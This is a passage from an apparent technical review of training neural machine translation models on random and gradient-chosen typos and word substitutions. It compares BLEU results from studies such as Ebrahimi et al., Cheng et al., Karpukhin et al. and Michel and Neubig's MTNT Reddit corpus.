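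For the training comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two models on the same four edits, abbreviated FIDS (flip, meaning replace a letter, insert, delete and swap). The black-box model, FIDS-B, trained on random edits, while the white-box model, FIDS-W, trained on edits that the program chose by gradient for each new batch of sentences. Both used the four edits in the proportions found in the collections of human errors.

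They compared these models with Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of Rand, Key and natural noise, and with a model they called "Ensemble". Half of Ensemble's corrupted sentences contained white-box errors, and the other half contained Rand or natural noise. The table gives BLEU scores for French and German:

| Training | French, clean | French, natural | French, white-box | German, clean | German, natural | German, white-box |
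|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 5.36 | 31.81 | 17.24 | 5.50 |
| FIDS-B | 34.48 | 21.59 | 13.60 | 28.27 | 20.22 | 10.79 |
| FIDS-W | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.94 | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.51 |
| Rand + Key + Natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 7.08 | 29.22 | 29.78 | 6.14 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 30.01 | 31.54 | 31.11 | 25.06 |

FIDS-B gained 2.42 points on natural noise in French and 2.98 in German. Belinkov and Bisk's best synthetic mixture, which lacked insertions and deletions, had gained 1.57 in German. FIDS-B also had an advantage because its error proportions came from the same collections of errors as the test. On clean text it lost 3.06 points in French and 3.54 in German, so it would only be worth using on text with many errors.

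FIDS-W did better on every test in the table and lost almost nothing on clean text. The two models with natural noise in their training data scored far higher on natural noise, but that training data used the same list of misspellings as the test. Rand + Key + Natural gave almost no protection against errors chosen against the model. Ensemble had the highest average over all the test sets in each of the three languages.

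The white-box scores exaggerate the gap between FIDS-B and FIDS-W because the two models were tested on different inputs. For each model trained only on black-box noise, Ebrahimi and colleagues added chosen errors to a test set that already contained that noise. FIDS-B's score of 13.60 therefore comes from sentences with a random error and a chosen error in the same word, whereas FIDS-W's score of 31.94 comes from easier sentences with only chosen errors. Training on random errors still gave some protection, since FIDS-B scored higher on its harder input than the ordinary model did on sentences with chosen errors alone.

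### How much the clean text explains

Part of FIDS-W's lead may also come from training on clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on white-box errors alone gave poor scores on clean text, so they trained FIDS-W on clean and corrupted sentences together. They do not state how much clean text they used to train FIDS-B, but they describe its training as similar to Belinkov and Bisk's, which used noisy copies of the whole training set.

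If FIDS-B was trained only on corrupted sentences, that alone could explain its losses on clean text. The letter-based model of Heigold and colleagues lost only 0.1 points on clean text after training on random errors, but half of its fine-tuning data was clean.

The models' difference on clean text could explain the gap on natural noise too. When every word contained a random FIDS error, the two models scored almost the same, at 32.62 and 32.72 in French and 27.35 and 27.38 in German. On German text without errors, FIDS-W led by 3.54 points. Natural noise leaves about 62% of the German tokens intact. If the lead grows in proportion to the share of correct words, it should be about 2.2 points on this text. The actual lead was 1.50 points.

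Key noise doesn't fit this explanation. It puts a typo in nearly every word, yet FIDS-W led by 2.70 points in French and 2.39 in German. Training on chosen errors may therefore have taught the model something that random errors did not. The comparison doesn't include a version of FIDS-B with the same share of clean text as FIDS-W, which would have separated the two effects.

### Chosen words that change the meaning

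Much of the later gradient-based work replaced whole words or subwords, which can more easily change a sentence's meaning. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with the French sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"). Without restrictions, their program replaced the first word with "construisant" ("building"). When they allowed only letter swaps, it produced "Puorquoi", which a French reader would still understand.

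They proposed counting an attack as successful only if it damages the translation more than the source sentence. They measured both with chrF, which scores the overlap of short runs of letters on a scale from 0 to 100. Against a French–English subword model, unrestricted replacements lowered the source sentence's similarity to the original by about 27 points and the translation's score by about 25%, so they failed this test. Letter swaps chosen by gradient lowered the source's similarity by about 12 points and the translation's score by about 18%, so they passed.

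In training, an error that changes the meaning of a source sentence also makes its paired translation wrong. Michel and colleagues report that training on attacks that preserve meaning made models more robust to attack without lowering their scores on ordinary test text.

### Random replacements with a second training signal

Some methods with "adversarial" in their name choose their errors at random. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial stability training, which has two versions. One replaces a random fifth of the words in a sentence, and words with similar embeddings (the vectors by which the network represents words) are more likely to be chosen as replacements. The other adds small random numbers to every embedding. The method uses the model's embeddings, so it is not strictly black-box, but it does not search for the most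 harmful change.

"Adversarial" refers to a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell the encoder's output for a corrupted sentence from its output for the original. The encoder trains to make the two indistinguishable. With $x'$ as the corrupted sentence, the full objective adds three losses:

$$J = L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y) + L_{\text{inv}}(x, x')$$

The first term is ordinary training, the second is training on corrupted sentences with correct translations, and the third comes from the discriminator.

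On Chinese–English validation data, ordinary training scored 41.38 BLEU. Adding the second term raised the score to 42.93, and adding the third raised it to 43.57. Random corruption thus produced 1.55 of the 2.19 points gained. These gains were on clean text, where the character CNNs of Belinkov and Bisk had lost points. One likely reason is that the clean sentences remained in the training data, and another is that replacing a word with a similar one does less damage than scrambling it.

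With five words replaced per sentence, scores fell to 21.03 for the ordinary model, 24.57 for the model trained on random numbers, and 30.42 for the model trained on replaced words. On clean text, the model trained on random numbers had scored higher than the one trained on replaced words. As in the letter experiments, training helped most against the kind of error it contained.

### Choosing words by gradient

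Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, chose the replacements by gradient. For each selected word $x_i$, a language model proposes a set $V_i$ of ten words that fit the context. From these the program takes

$$x_i' = \arg\max_{x \in V_i} \cos\big(e(x) - e(x_i),\, g_i\big)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of a word and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at position $i$. The formula selects the word whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program then makes similar replacements among the preceding target words that the decoder receives as input during training. The words that the decoder has to predict stay correct.

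The experiments used the Transformer, by then the standard network design in translation. On five Chinese–English test sets, the paper's method scored an average of 2.23 points above the ordinary model. SwitchOut, which replaces source and target words at random, scored 1.12 points above it, about half the improvement.

Most of the gain came from errors on the target side, which noise training leaves clean. The source-side errors, the part most comparable to noise training, contributed little. With the language models included, the score on validation data was 45.08. Adding chosen errors to the source sentence alone raised it to 45.23, and adding them to the decoder's input (the target side) alone raised it to 46.26. Adding both raised it to 46.95.

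Cheng and colleagues also tested sentences in which 15% of the words were replaced with similar ones. Compared with their scores on clean text, the ordinary model lost 8.88 points, a Transformer with stability training lost 7.32, and the new method lost 7.06. Choosing the errors by gradient raised scores on clean and noisy text by similar amounts and reduced the loss from noise only slightly more than random replacement did. Cheng and colleagues did not report SwitchOut's scores on noisy text.

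Two later methods extended this approach. *AdvAug* (2020) also trains on points between the embeddings of several corrupted sentences and reports gains of up to 4.9 BLEU points over the ordinary Transformer. *PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces whole phrases and reports better translations and greater robustness than earlier methods.

### Learning to generate the errors

In *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant trained a second network to produce the errors. It trains at the same time as the translation model and learns to suggest words that fit the sentence but raise that model's loss. They objected that earlier papers lacked two simple baselines: random word replacement, and training on clean batches of twice the size. The second matters because adding a corrupted copy of each sentence doubles the number of examples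 in every training step.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 subwords, the ordinary English–German model scored 26.1 BLEU on clean text. Doubling the batch size raised the score to 26.7, random replacement raised it to 26.4, and the learned generator raised it to 26.8. Almost all of the learned generator's improvement could have come from larger batches.

Robustness was a different matter. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant compared each model's translation of noisy text with its own translation of the clean version, again using BLEU. Higher scores mean that the noise changed less:

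| Training (32,000 subwords) | Replaced words | Letter errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.7 | 28.3 |
| Double batch | 45.9 | 27.4 |
| Random replacement | 49.4 | 29.6 |
| Learned generator | 52.1 | 31.4 |

Random replacement gave about half of the generator's improvement on replaced words and somewhat less on letter errors. With 40,000 subwords, it gave most of the improvement on letter errors, scoring 30.9 compared with 31.5 for the generator and 27.8 for the ordinary model. None of these models had trained on letter errors. The score measures the stability of the translations, not their quality.

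Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant could not reproduce the English–German results reported for doubly adversarial inputs, even after corresponding with one of the method's developers. Their version did work on a small German–English data set, where it scored 34.9, compared with 35.0 for their own generator, 34.0 for random replacement and 33.5 for ordinary training.

### The same noise with and without an attack

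Tan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, isolated the effect of the attack more cleanly. Their method pairs two models that translate in opposite directions and share source-language embeddings. An attack step adjusts these embeddings so that the forward model gets worse while the backward model continues to work, which is meant to preserve the meaning. The method then corrupts 30% of the tokens, deleting a fifth of these and replacing each of the others with the nearest token in the adjusted embeddings.

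The control model trained on the same mixture of deletions and replacements, but with the original embeddings and no attack step. The table shows how much of its clean BLEU score each model lost when 30% of the test tokens had been replaced or deleted:

| Source language and noise | No fine-tuning | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, replaced | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| German, replaced | 44% | 40% | 37% |
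| French, replaced | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| Chinese, deleted | 63% | 59% | 56% |
| German, deleted | 74% | 72% | 69% |
| French, deleted | 74% | 73% | 71% |

The attack step reduced the loss by one to three percentage points. For replaced tokens, simple corruption had already produced most of the improvement in Chinese and French and about half of it in German. For deleted tokens, the attack step contributed relatively more, but both models still lost most of their score. When measured with COMET instead of BLEU, the attack step's advantage on replaced tokens almost disappeared in German and became a slight disadvantage in French.

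The control had one advantage because its replacements came from the same rule as those in the test. Neither model was tested on human errors, which Tan and colleagues left for future work in the 2021 preprint, so the experiment can't show whether the attack step would help with real typos.

### What the choice of errors costs

Published estimates of how much the search for harmful errors adds to training time vary, partly because the methods differ:

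| Errors in training | Training time, ordinary training = 1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | about 1 | Takase and Kiyono |
| Words from a learned generator | 1.5 | Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant |
| Gradient-based changes to embeddings | 2.3 to 3 | Takase and Kiyono |
| Letters chosen by gradient | 3 | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
| Doubly adversarial inputs | 3.5 | Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant |

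Cheng and colleagues put the overhead of doubly adversarial inputs at no more than 20%. That figure refers to the function that generates the errors and may leave out the extra training on the corrupted sentences.

*Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of cost and benefit. It estimates that one training run of a large English–German model with gradient-based changes cost about $1,800 on rented hardware. It compares this method with random word replacement and with word dropout, which sets randomly chosen embeddings to zero.

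On clean text, the large model scored 26.88 BLEU with ordinary training, 27.34 with gradient-based changes and 27.57 with random replacement. Random replacement took a third as long as the gradient-based method. It also scored higher with 20 million additional back-translated sentence pairs, at 29.73 compared with 29.43.

On a small corpus of 160,000 sentence pairs, the gradient method scored 36.09 and random replacement scored 35.53 after the same number of training steps. When Takase and Kiyono doubled the steps for the faster methods, so that all the methods trained for about the same time, a combination of replacement and word dropout reached 36.22. The difference of 0.13 points is too small to establish which is better, so the gradient method's extra computation brought no clear benefit.

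They also replaced 10% of the words in the test sentences with random ones. The ordinary model scored 17.80 on this text, and gradient-based training raised the score only to 18.08. A model trained on random words scored 18.93, while one trained on random words with similar embeddings scored 23.13, although these replacements were less like the errors in the test. All of these errors replaced whole words, so the result may not apply to typos.

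A corpus corrupted with black-box errors can also be reused to train any number of models, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues had to generate new white-box errors throughout training.

Black-box training does not protect against the worst case, such as the typo that changes "therapist" to "psychopath". White-box training offers more protection, but how much is uncertain because Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their trained models only against the fast one-shot search used in training, not against the slower searches that had removed or replaced particular words.

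## 2019: random errors that prepare a model for human typos

In the first experiments, training on random errors gave little protection against human misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk's best synthetic mixture added 1.57 BLEU points on German text with natural noise, and FIDS-B added 2.98. In 2019, Karpukhin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research gained 10.85 points with a mixture of random letter edits and lost only 0.67 on clean text.

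### One draw for each word

Their program makes a separate random draw for every token of the source sentence. With a probability of 60%, the token stays as it is. Otherwise it receives one of four edits, each with a probability of 10%:

| Edit | What the program does | "noise" might become |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes a letter | noie |
| Insertion | Adds a random letter at a random position | noidse |
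| Substitution | Replaces a letter with a random one | noibe |
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters | nosie |

The program chooses the letter to edit at random. It doesn't edit one-character tokens, and its swaps never move the first or last letter of a word. Each time a sentence repeats in training, the program draws new errors for it.

Most words in the training text therefore keep their correct spelling, but very few sentences stay completely clean. For a sentence of ten tokens, the probability is

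$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. It rises to 1% if one of the ten is a full stop, which the program cannot edit. Even so, the network meets each word more often in its correct spelling than in all its misspellings together, which is probably why the method costs so little on clean text.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained a Transformer with a character CNN on TED talks in German, French and Czech, with about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. They used Belinkov and Bisk's collections of human errors only for testing.

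### Scores on human typos

The test sets contained natural noise at several rates. The scores are in BLEU:

| Source language | Tokens with an error | Clean training | Noise training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.44% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| German | 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
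| French | 3.32% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.47% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
| French | 53.74% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.56% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.14% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.53% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

To compare the languages, one can divide the points that noise training won back by the points that the ordinary model lost to the typos. At the highest noise rate this gives

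$$\text{German: } \frac{23.34 - 12.49}{34.20 - 12.49} = \frac{10.85}{21.71} \approx 50\%$$

$$\text{French: } \frac{7.95}{28.13} \approx 28\% \qquad \text{Czech: } \frac{2.27}{10.84} \approx 21\%$$

Even the German model, the most successful of the three, still scored more than ten points lower on this text than on clean text.

Noise training produces its large gains on text in which a quarter to a half of the tokens contain an error. At the lowest error rate, which Karpukhin and colleagues report in the preprint but not in the workshop paper, it added 0.22 points in German and subtracted 0.12 in Czech. Interpolating between the reported rates suggests that noise training starts to help when about 1.8% of tokens contain an error in German and 2.3% in Czech. French was the only language in which the noise-trained model scored higher at every rate. These estimates are rough, since Karpukhin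 and colleagues give one score per condition and a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance.

Whether real text contains enough errors for training on noise to help depends on who wrote it. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel et al., 2021) reports error rates of 4.7% of tokens in English essays by native speakers, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in Czech essays by second-language learners. These figures include mistakes in grammar and punctuation, so the rates for misspellings alone must be lower. In the paper's experiments on synthetic errors, models trained on noise began to outperform ordinary ones at error rates of 5% or less.

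### Which edits matter

Karpukhin and colleagues then trained German models on one kind of edit at a time, and others on the mixture with one kind removed. The test text had natural noise at the highest rate. The ordinary model scored 12.49 on it and the full mixture 23.34:

| Edit | Alone | Gain over clean training | Mixture without it | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 4.90 | 14.96 | 8.38 |
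| Insertion | 15.00 | 2.51 | 18.81 | 4.53 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | 3.11 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 1.55 | 23.07 | 0.27 |

Deletion matters most on both measures, followed by insertion. Karpukhin and colleagues observed the same trend in French and Czech.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the amount. Each edit alone affected 10% of the tokens, while the full mixture affected 40%. The increase from 17.39 for deletion alone to 23.34 for the mixture could therefore come from greater variety or from more errors. A model trained with 40% deletions would have distinguished these explanations, but Karpukhin and colleagues do not report one.

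Without deletion, the mixture still corrupted at least 30% of the tokens, but the model scored no higher than one trained with insertion alone at 10%. Removing swap reduced the number of synthetic errors by as much as removing deletion did, but barely lowered the score. The amount of noise can't explain that difference, so deletion must contribute something that the other edits do not.

### Moved letters or familiar misspellings

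Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters. The filters of a character CNN respond to particular letters at particular distances from each other. If a typist replaces the l in "selbst" ("self"), the other five letters stay in place. If the typist leaves it out and writes "sebst", the last three letters move one place to the left, and an extra letter would move them to the right. Training on such words should make the network less sensitive to these shifts.

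On this account, substitutions should help least, because they don't move any letters. Swaps, which move two letters by one place, should help a little more, and deletions and insertions should help most. The models trained on a single type of edit ranked in that order, but the mixtures did not follow it, since removing substitutions hurt performance much more than removing swaps. A swap is equivalent to deleting a letter and reinserting it one place later, so swaps may have been redundant in a mixture that already included deletions and insertions. It is harder to explain why substitutions did slight harm alone but helped considerably in the mixture, though variation between runs may be part of the reason.

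Deletion may also have a simpler advantage, which is that it produces few distinct misspellings. Deleting one letter from "selbst" gives six misspellings, each making up about 1.7% of the word's appearances in training. With an alphabet of 26 letters, substitution gives 150, each making up less than 0.1%. A network could therefore learn "sebst" as one more spelling of "selbst" without becoming tolerant of moved letters. Insertion does not fit this explanation, because it produces about as many forms as substitution, yet it helped on its own and substitution did not. Separate scores for human deletions, insertions and substitutions would have tested both ideas.

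Karpukhin and colleagues did count how many of the human errors a single edit can produce:

| Source language | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution | Swap | Share of lost BLEU recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.6% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| French | 11.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Czech | 6.6% | 6.1% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 21% |

Deletions, insertions and swaps together account for 49% of the errors in German, 26% in French and 13% in Czech, and recovery declines in the same order. With only three languages, this pattern is suggestive at best. Substitutions do not follow it, since they make up most of the Czech errors that a single edit can produce, yet the Czech model recovered least. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that random substitutions are poor imitations of real ones. The Czech learners, for example, often confused z with s and g with k, and a program that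 picks letters at random will seldom choose those pairs.

### What had changed since 2018

The German test conditions were close to those of Belinkov and Bisk. In both experiments the ordinary model scored between 34 and 35 on clean text and between 12 and 15 with natural noise in about 40% of the tokens. The training differed in at least four ways:

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
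|---|---|---|
| Network | Recurrent, with a character CNN | Transformer, with a character CNN |
| Synthetic errors | Swaps, shuffled letters, neighbouring keys | Deletions, insertions, substitutions, swaps |
| Words corrupted | Nearly all | About 40% |
| Errors on each pass | The same | New |
| Best gain on German natural noise | 1.57 | 10.85 |

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success mainly to deletions and insertions. The ablation supports this, but FIDS-B had also trained on both and gained far less, so other changes probably contributed. The Transformer architecture alone did not protect against typos, because the ordinary Transformer lost as much to them as the older network had. But the Transformer may have learned more from noisy examples than the older network did.

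The lower noise rate is also a plausible cause. A network that almost never sees correct spellings has little chance to link them to the misspelled forms, and when most of the words around a typo are also damaged, there is less context for guessing the intended word. Karpukhin and colleagues tried only one rate for the full mixture. Later evidence suggests that the best rate depends on the text. Náplava and colleagues trained grammatical taggers at several rates, and the taggers did best when the training text was about as noisy as the test text. In experiments on damaged manuscripts, *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) likewise found that models trained with more noise lost less on noisy input but scored lower on clean input.

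### Fixed and fresh errors

Noise training is supposed to minimise the average loss over all the corrupted versions of a sentence. A fixed noisy copy, such as Belinkov and Bisk used, contains only one version of each sentence, however many passes the training takes. Generating fresh errors gives a new version on every pass. If a word occurs ten times in the corpus and the noise rate is 40%, a fixed copy contains about four misspellings of it. Thirty passes with fresh errors produce about 120, most of them different.

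More versions give a better estimate of the average and make it harder for the network to memorise particular errors, but they also slow learning. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) pointed out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that a network needs many more presentations of the data when it has to average over noise.

Fixed errors probably did not cause the failure of 2018, though. Belinkov and Bisk's German model, trained on one fixed copy of the training text with shuffled letters, translated newly shuffled sentences almost as well as the ordinary model translated clean text. One copy was evidently enough to learn that kind of noise in general, at least when it corrupted nearly every word, but what the model learned did not transfer to other kinds. Karpukhin and colleagues did not train a model on a fixed copy of their own mixture, so it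 remains unknown how much fresh errors contributed.

### Typos held back from training

Belinkov and Bisk had trained and tested on human typos from the same table. Karpukhin and colleagues ran a stricter test by splitting the collection of human typos in two, training on one part and testing on the other. They expected this to show the most that noise training could achieve, but the model behaved much like one trained without noise. They give no scores, and suggest that the typos were too uniform to teach the network anything general.

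If the result is reliable, the 2018 model had largely memorised a list of misspellings, and random edits prepare a model better for unfamiliar human typos than a limited collection of real ones does. A few thousand human misspellings cover only a small part of what people might type, whereas the random program can keep generating new ones.

### Noise as regularisation

Karpukhin and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit to dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside the network to zero, so that no part of the network can depend too heavily on any other. Removing random letters from the input similarly keeps the network from depending on any single letter to recognise a word.

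They also cite a mathematical result about noise on inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network that receives a list of numbers $x$ and should produce a target $t$. During training, a small random number $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ is added to each input $x_i$, independently of the others. For a network with one output $y(x)$, a Taylor expansion gives

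$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

Inserting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise removes the terms with a single $\xi_i$, since their mean is zero:

$$\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx \frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y-t)\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

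The last term drops out when one also averages over the training data. At the minimum, the network's output is almost equal to the average target for each input, so the differences $y-t$ cancel, up to an error too small to matter here. What remains is the ordinary error plus a penalty:

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The penalty is large when small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, so training with noise favours smoother functions. In the simplest case, $y = wx$, the penalty is exactly $\eta^2 w^2/2$, which keeps the weight $w$ small. Bishop derived a similar penalty for the cross-entropy error, which is related to the loss used in translation.

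Typos do not meet the conditions of Bishop's proof. Replacing a letter is too large a change for the approximation it uses, as Ebrahimi and colleagues' rough gradient estimates show, and deleting a letter shifts everything after it. Bishop's result is therefore an analogy for noise training on text, and cannot be used to predict how well such training will work.

A derivation for whole words fits text better. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, examined a model that predicts each word $b$ from the preceding word $a$. With probability $\gamma$, their program replaces $a$ with a word drawn at random according to word frequency. The model then learns

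$$p_\gamma(b \mid a) = (1-\gamma)\, p(b \mid a) + \gamma\, p(b)$$

This is a blend of the prediction from the preceding word and the overall frequency of $b$. Older language models used the same kind of blend to handle rare word sequences. Suppose "Francisco" follows "San" in 80% of cases and makes up 0.1% of all words. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the model learns a probability of about 72%. It depends less on any one word, but it is also less confident when that word is correct. A typo usually leaves a word recognisable, so this loss of confidence should be smaller for letter edits than for random replacement.

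The theory of dropout is less settled than the comparison suggests. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) connects replacement noise to dropout and to a penalty on large weights, but *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) argues that attempts to rewrite dropout as a penalty on the original loss are ill-founded.

Regularisation probably explains little of the gain on typos. If it were the main effect, scores on clean test sentences should also have risen, especially with so little training data. They rose by 0.33 points in French but fell in German and Czech. Both models also already used dropout. In an English–German experiment on a TED corpus of similar size, Xie and colleagues gained 1.0 BLEU point on clean text by adding noise only to the target side, but just 0.2 by adding it only to the source side.

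### Later experiments with subword models

The 2019 model took individual characters as input, whereas most translation systems use subwords. As late as 2024, Peters and Martins called it "an open question" whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors. Several experiments described below are relevant, but none trains a subword model on the same random mixture and tests it on human typos.

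In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) trained Transformers on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, more than twenty times as many as in the TED corpora. Without noise training, the character CNN offered no advantage over a subword model. When 30% of the German words contained a human misspelling, the character CNN's score fell from 27.08 to 11.59 and the subword model's from 28.04 to 11.48.

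They then fine-tuned the subword model on data in which half of the sentences had one misspelled word. Its score on the noisy text rose to 27.51, recovering 97% of the loss. The recovery was 60% from English into German. Subword models can evidently learn misspellings, even from a very low noise rate. But the errors in training and testing came from the same published lists, and the split that Karpukhin and colleagues tried gives reason to doubt that the improvement would extend to other typos. Scores on clean text also rose slightly, perhaps only because of the additional training, since Passban and colleagues report no model fine-tuned on clean text alone for comparison.

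Subword models can also become more robust to typos without training on them. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduced a variant of byte pair encoding that randomly skips merges during training. With a 10% chance of skipping each merge, "unrelated" may be split into "un", "relat" and "ed" on one pass and into different pieces on the next. The network learns what the smaller pieces mean, and those pieces remain when a typo breaks up a familiar word.

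In the test text, about 10% of the words had a letter inserted, deleted or replaced. In German–English translation, the new method raised the score on this text from 29.71 to 32.03, and on clean text from 32.69 to 34.19. Much of the improvement was therefore general, but the loss from typos also shrank from 2.98 to 2.16 points. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, the score on clean text rose by only 0.45 points, while the loss from typos shrank from 3.14 to 1.88. These typos were synthetic, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on human ones.

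Náplava and colleagues ran the most realistic test, using 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into an online translation service. They had each sentence corrected by hand and translated into English. A strong Czech–English system scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. The same system trained on a mixture of clean and noisy text scored 50.5 and 47.0. It recovered about half of the points lost to errors, roughly the same share that Karpukhin and colleagues had recovered in German, and lost 0.4 points on corrected text. However, the errors in its training data were not purely random, because Náplava and colleagues had matched their types and frequencies to corpora of corrected Czech writing.

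## 2019 to 2023: social media text

Training on random letter edits can prepare a translation model for typos, but social media posts differ from edited prose in many other ways. Most tests of noise training on such text have used MTNT ("machine translation of noisy text"), a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations (Michel and Neubig, 2018). The comments appear as their writers posted them, whereas earlier test sets contained errors that researchers had inserted into clean text.

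### How Michel and Neubig chose the comments

Michel and Neubig gathered comments in English, French and Japanese. They removed those that contained links, came from bots or were in another language, and compared the rest with a large clean corpus. To be kept, an English or French comment had to contain at least one word missing from that corpus. In all three languages, at least one line also had to receive a lower probability score than 99% of the corpus's own sentences from a language model trained on the corpus. They then discarded the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of characters, and sent 15,000 comments per language to translators. Each translation direction has a hand-checked test set of about 1,000 sentence pairs. The training sets range from 5,775 pairs for English–Japanese to 36,058 for English–French.

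These filters select unusual text, whether or not it contains mistakes. A correctly spelled comment about a new video game could pass both, because the clean corpus would not contain the game's name and the comment's style would be very different from that of news and parliamentary debates.

The comments are unusual in many ways:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Misspelling | "recieve" for "receive" |
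| Spoken language | "chais pas" for "je ne sais pas" ("I don't know") |
| Internet slang | "tbh" for "to be honest" |
| Code-switching (mixing languages) | "This is so kawaii", with the Japanese word for "cute" |
| Reddit jargon | "upvote", "sub" |

There are also names without capitals, dialect words, missing words, emojis and partly masked swear words.

Misspellings are the most common feature that Michel and Neubig could count automatically, but they are still fairly rare. The online checker Grammarly found 2.18 per 100 tokens in the English comments, compared with 0.21 in a news test set. The comments also had 0.56 grammar errors, 0.29 emojis and 0.24 swear words per 100 tokens. For French, Michel and Neubig used the checker in Microsoft Word, which flagged 4.60 misspellings per 100 tokens. That figure is too high, because Word seems to count names as errors and flagged 2.78 per 100 tokens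 even in edited news.

### Random letter errors and Reddit comments

Karpukhin and colleagues tested their mixture of random letter edits on MTNT and found no clear effect. Noise training lowered the score from 21.1 to 20.6 BLEU for English–French and raised it from 23.6 to 24.1 for French–English. They called the result preliminary because they had not tried many recipes.

The low rate of misspellings in MTNT's English comments could explain why noise training has little effect on scores there. In experiments with inserted human typos, noise training began to help when about 2% of tokens contained an error, which is roughly the rate in those comments. At that rate, it should change the score by only a few tenths of a point in either direction.

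The same experiments suggest that misspellings cause little of MTNT's difficulty. Judging by the ordinary model's losses on German and French text with few typos, misspellings at MTNT's English rate should lower BLEU by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Michel and Neubig's English–French model scored 33.52 on news and 21.77 on MTNT, a gap of almost 12 points. BLEU scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable, but misspellings are unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

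A program that makes one random edit per word also cannot produce many of the unusual spellings. Karpukhin and colleagues cite "catho", a common French short form of "catholique" ("Catholic") that drops five letters. French speakers shorten words this way by convention, so a model has to learn "catho" much as it learns any other word.

### Imitating Reddit's noise

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to reproduce more features of Reddit comments. They began with a small French–English recurrent network trained on 1.86 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. It scored 14.42 BLEU on MTNT before they fine-tuned it on 100,000 altered pairs from the same corpus.

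Their first method used rules. For each token, the program added noise with these probabilities:

| Noise | Probability | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 4% | Adds or drops a random letter |
| Grammar error | 1.5% | Inserts a random function word |
| Profanity | 0.7% | Inserts a swear word and its translation |
| Emoticon | 0.2% | Inserts the same emoticon on both sides |

The probabilities are close to the rates Michel and Neubig counted in the French comments. A twenty-token sentence receives 1.3 errors on average. Unlike noise training in the strict sense, this method also adds noise to the target sentences.

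The second method used back-translation, which creates training pairs by machine-translating text, usually from the target language into the source language. Vaibhav and colleagues trained a French-to-English model and an English-to-French model, both on a mixture of TED talks and MTNT. They translated 100,000 French sentences from the parliamentary corpus into English with the first model and back into French with the second. The resulting French contained translation errors and some of the style of the models' training data.

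In a variant called tagged back-translation, each training sentence for these two models began with a tag naming its source data set. Vaibhav and colleagues then put the MTNT tag on the parliamentary sentences, and the models produced much more informal French.

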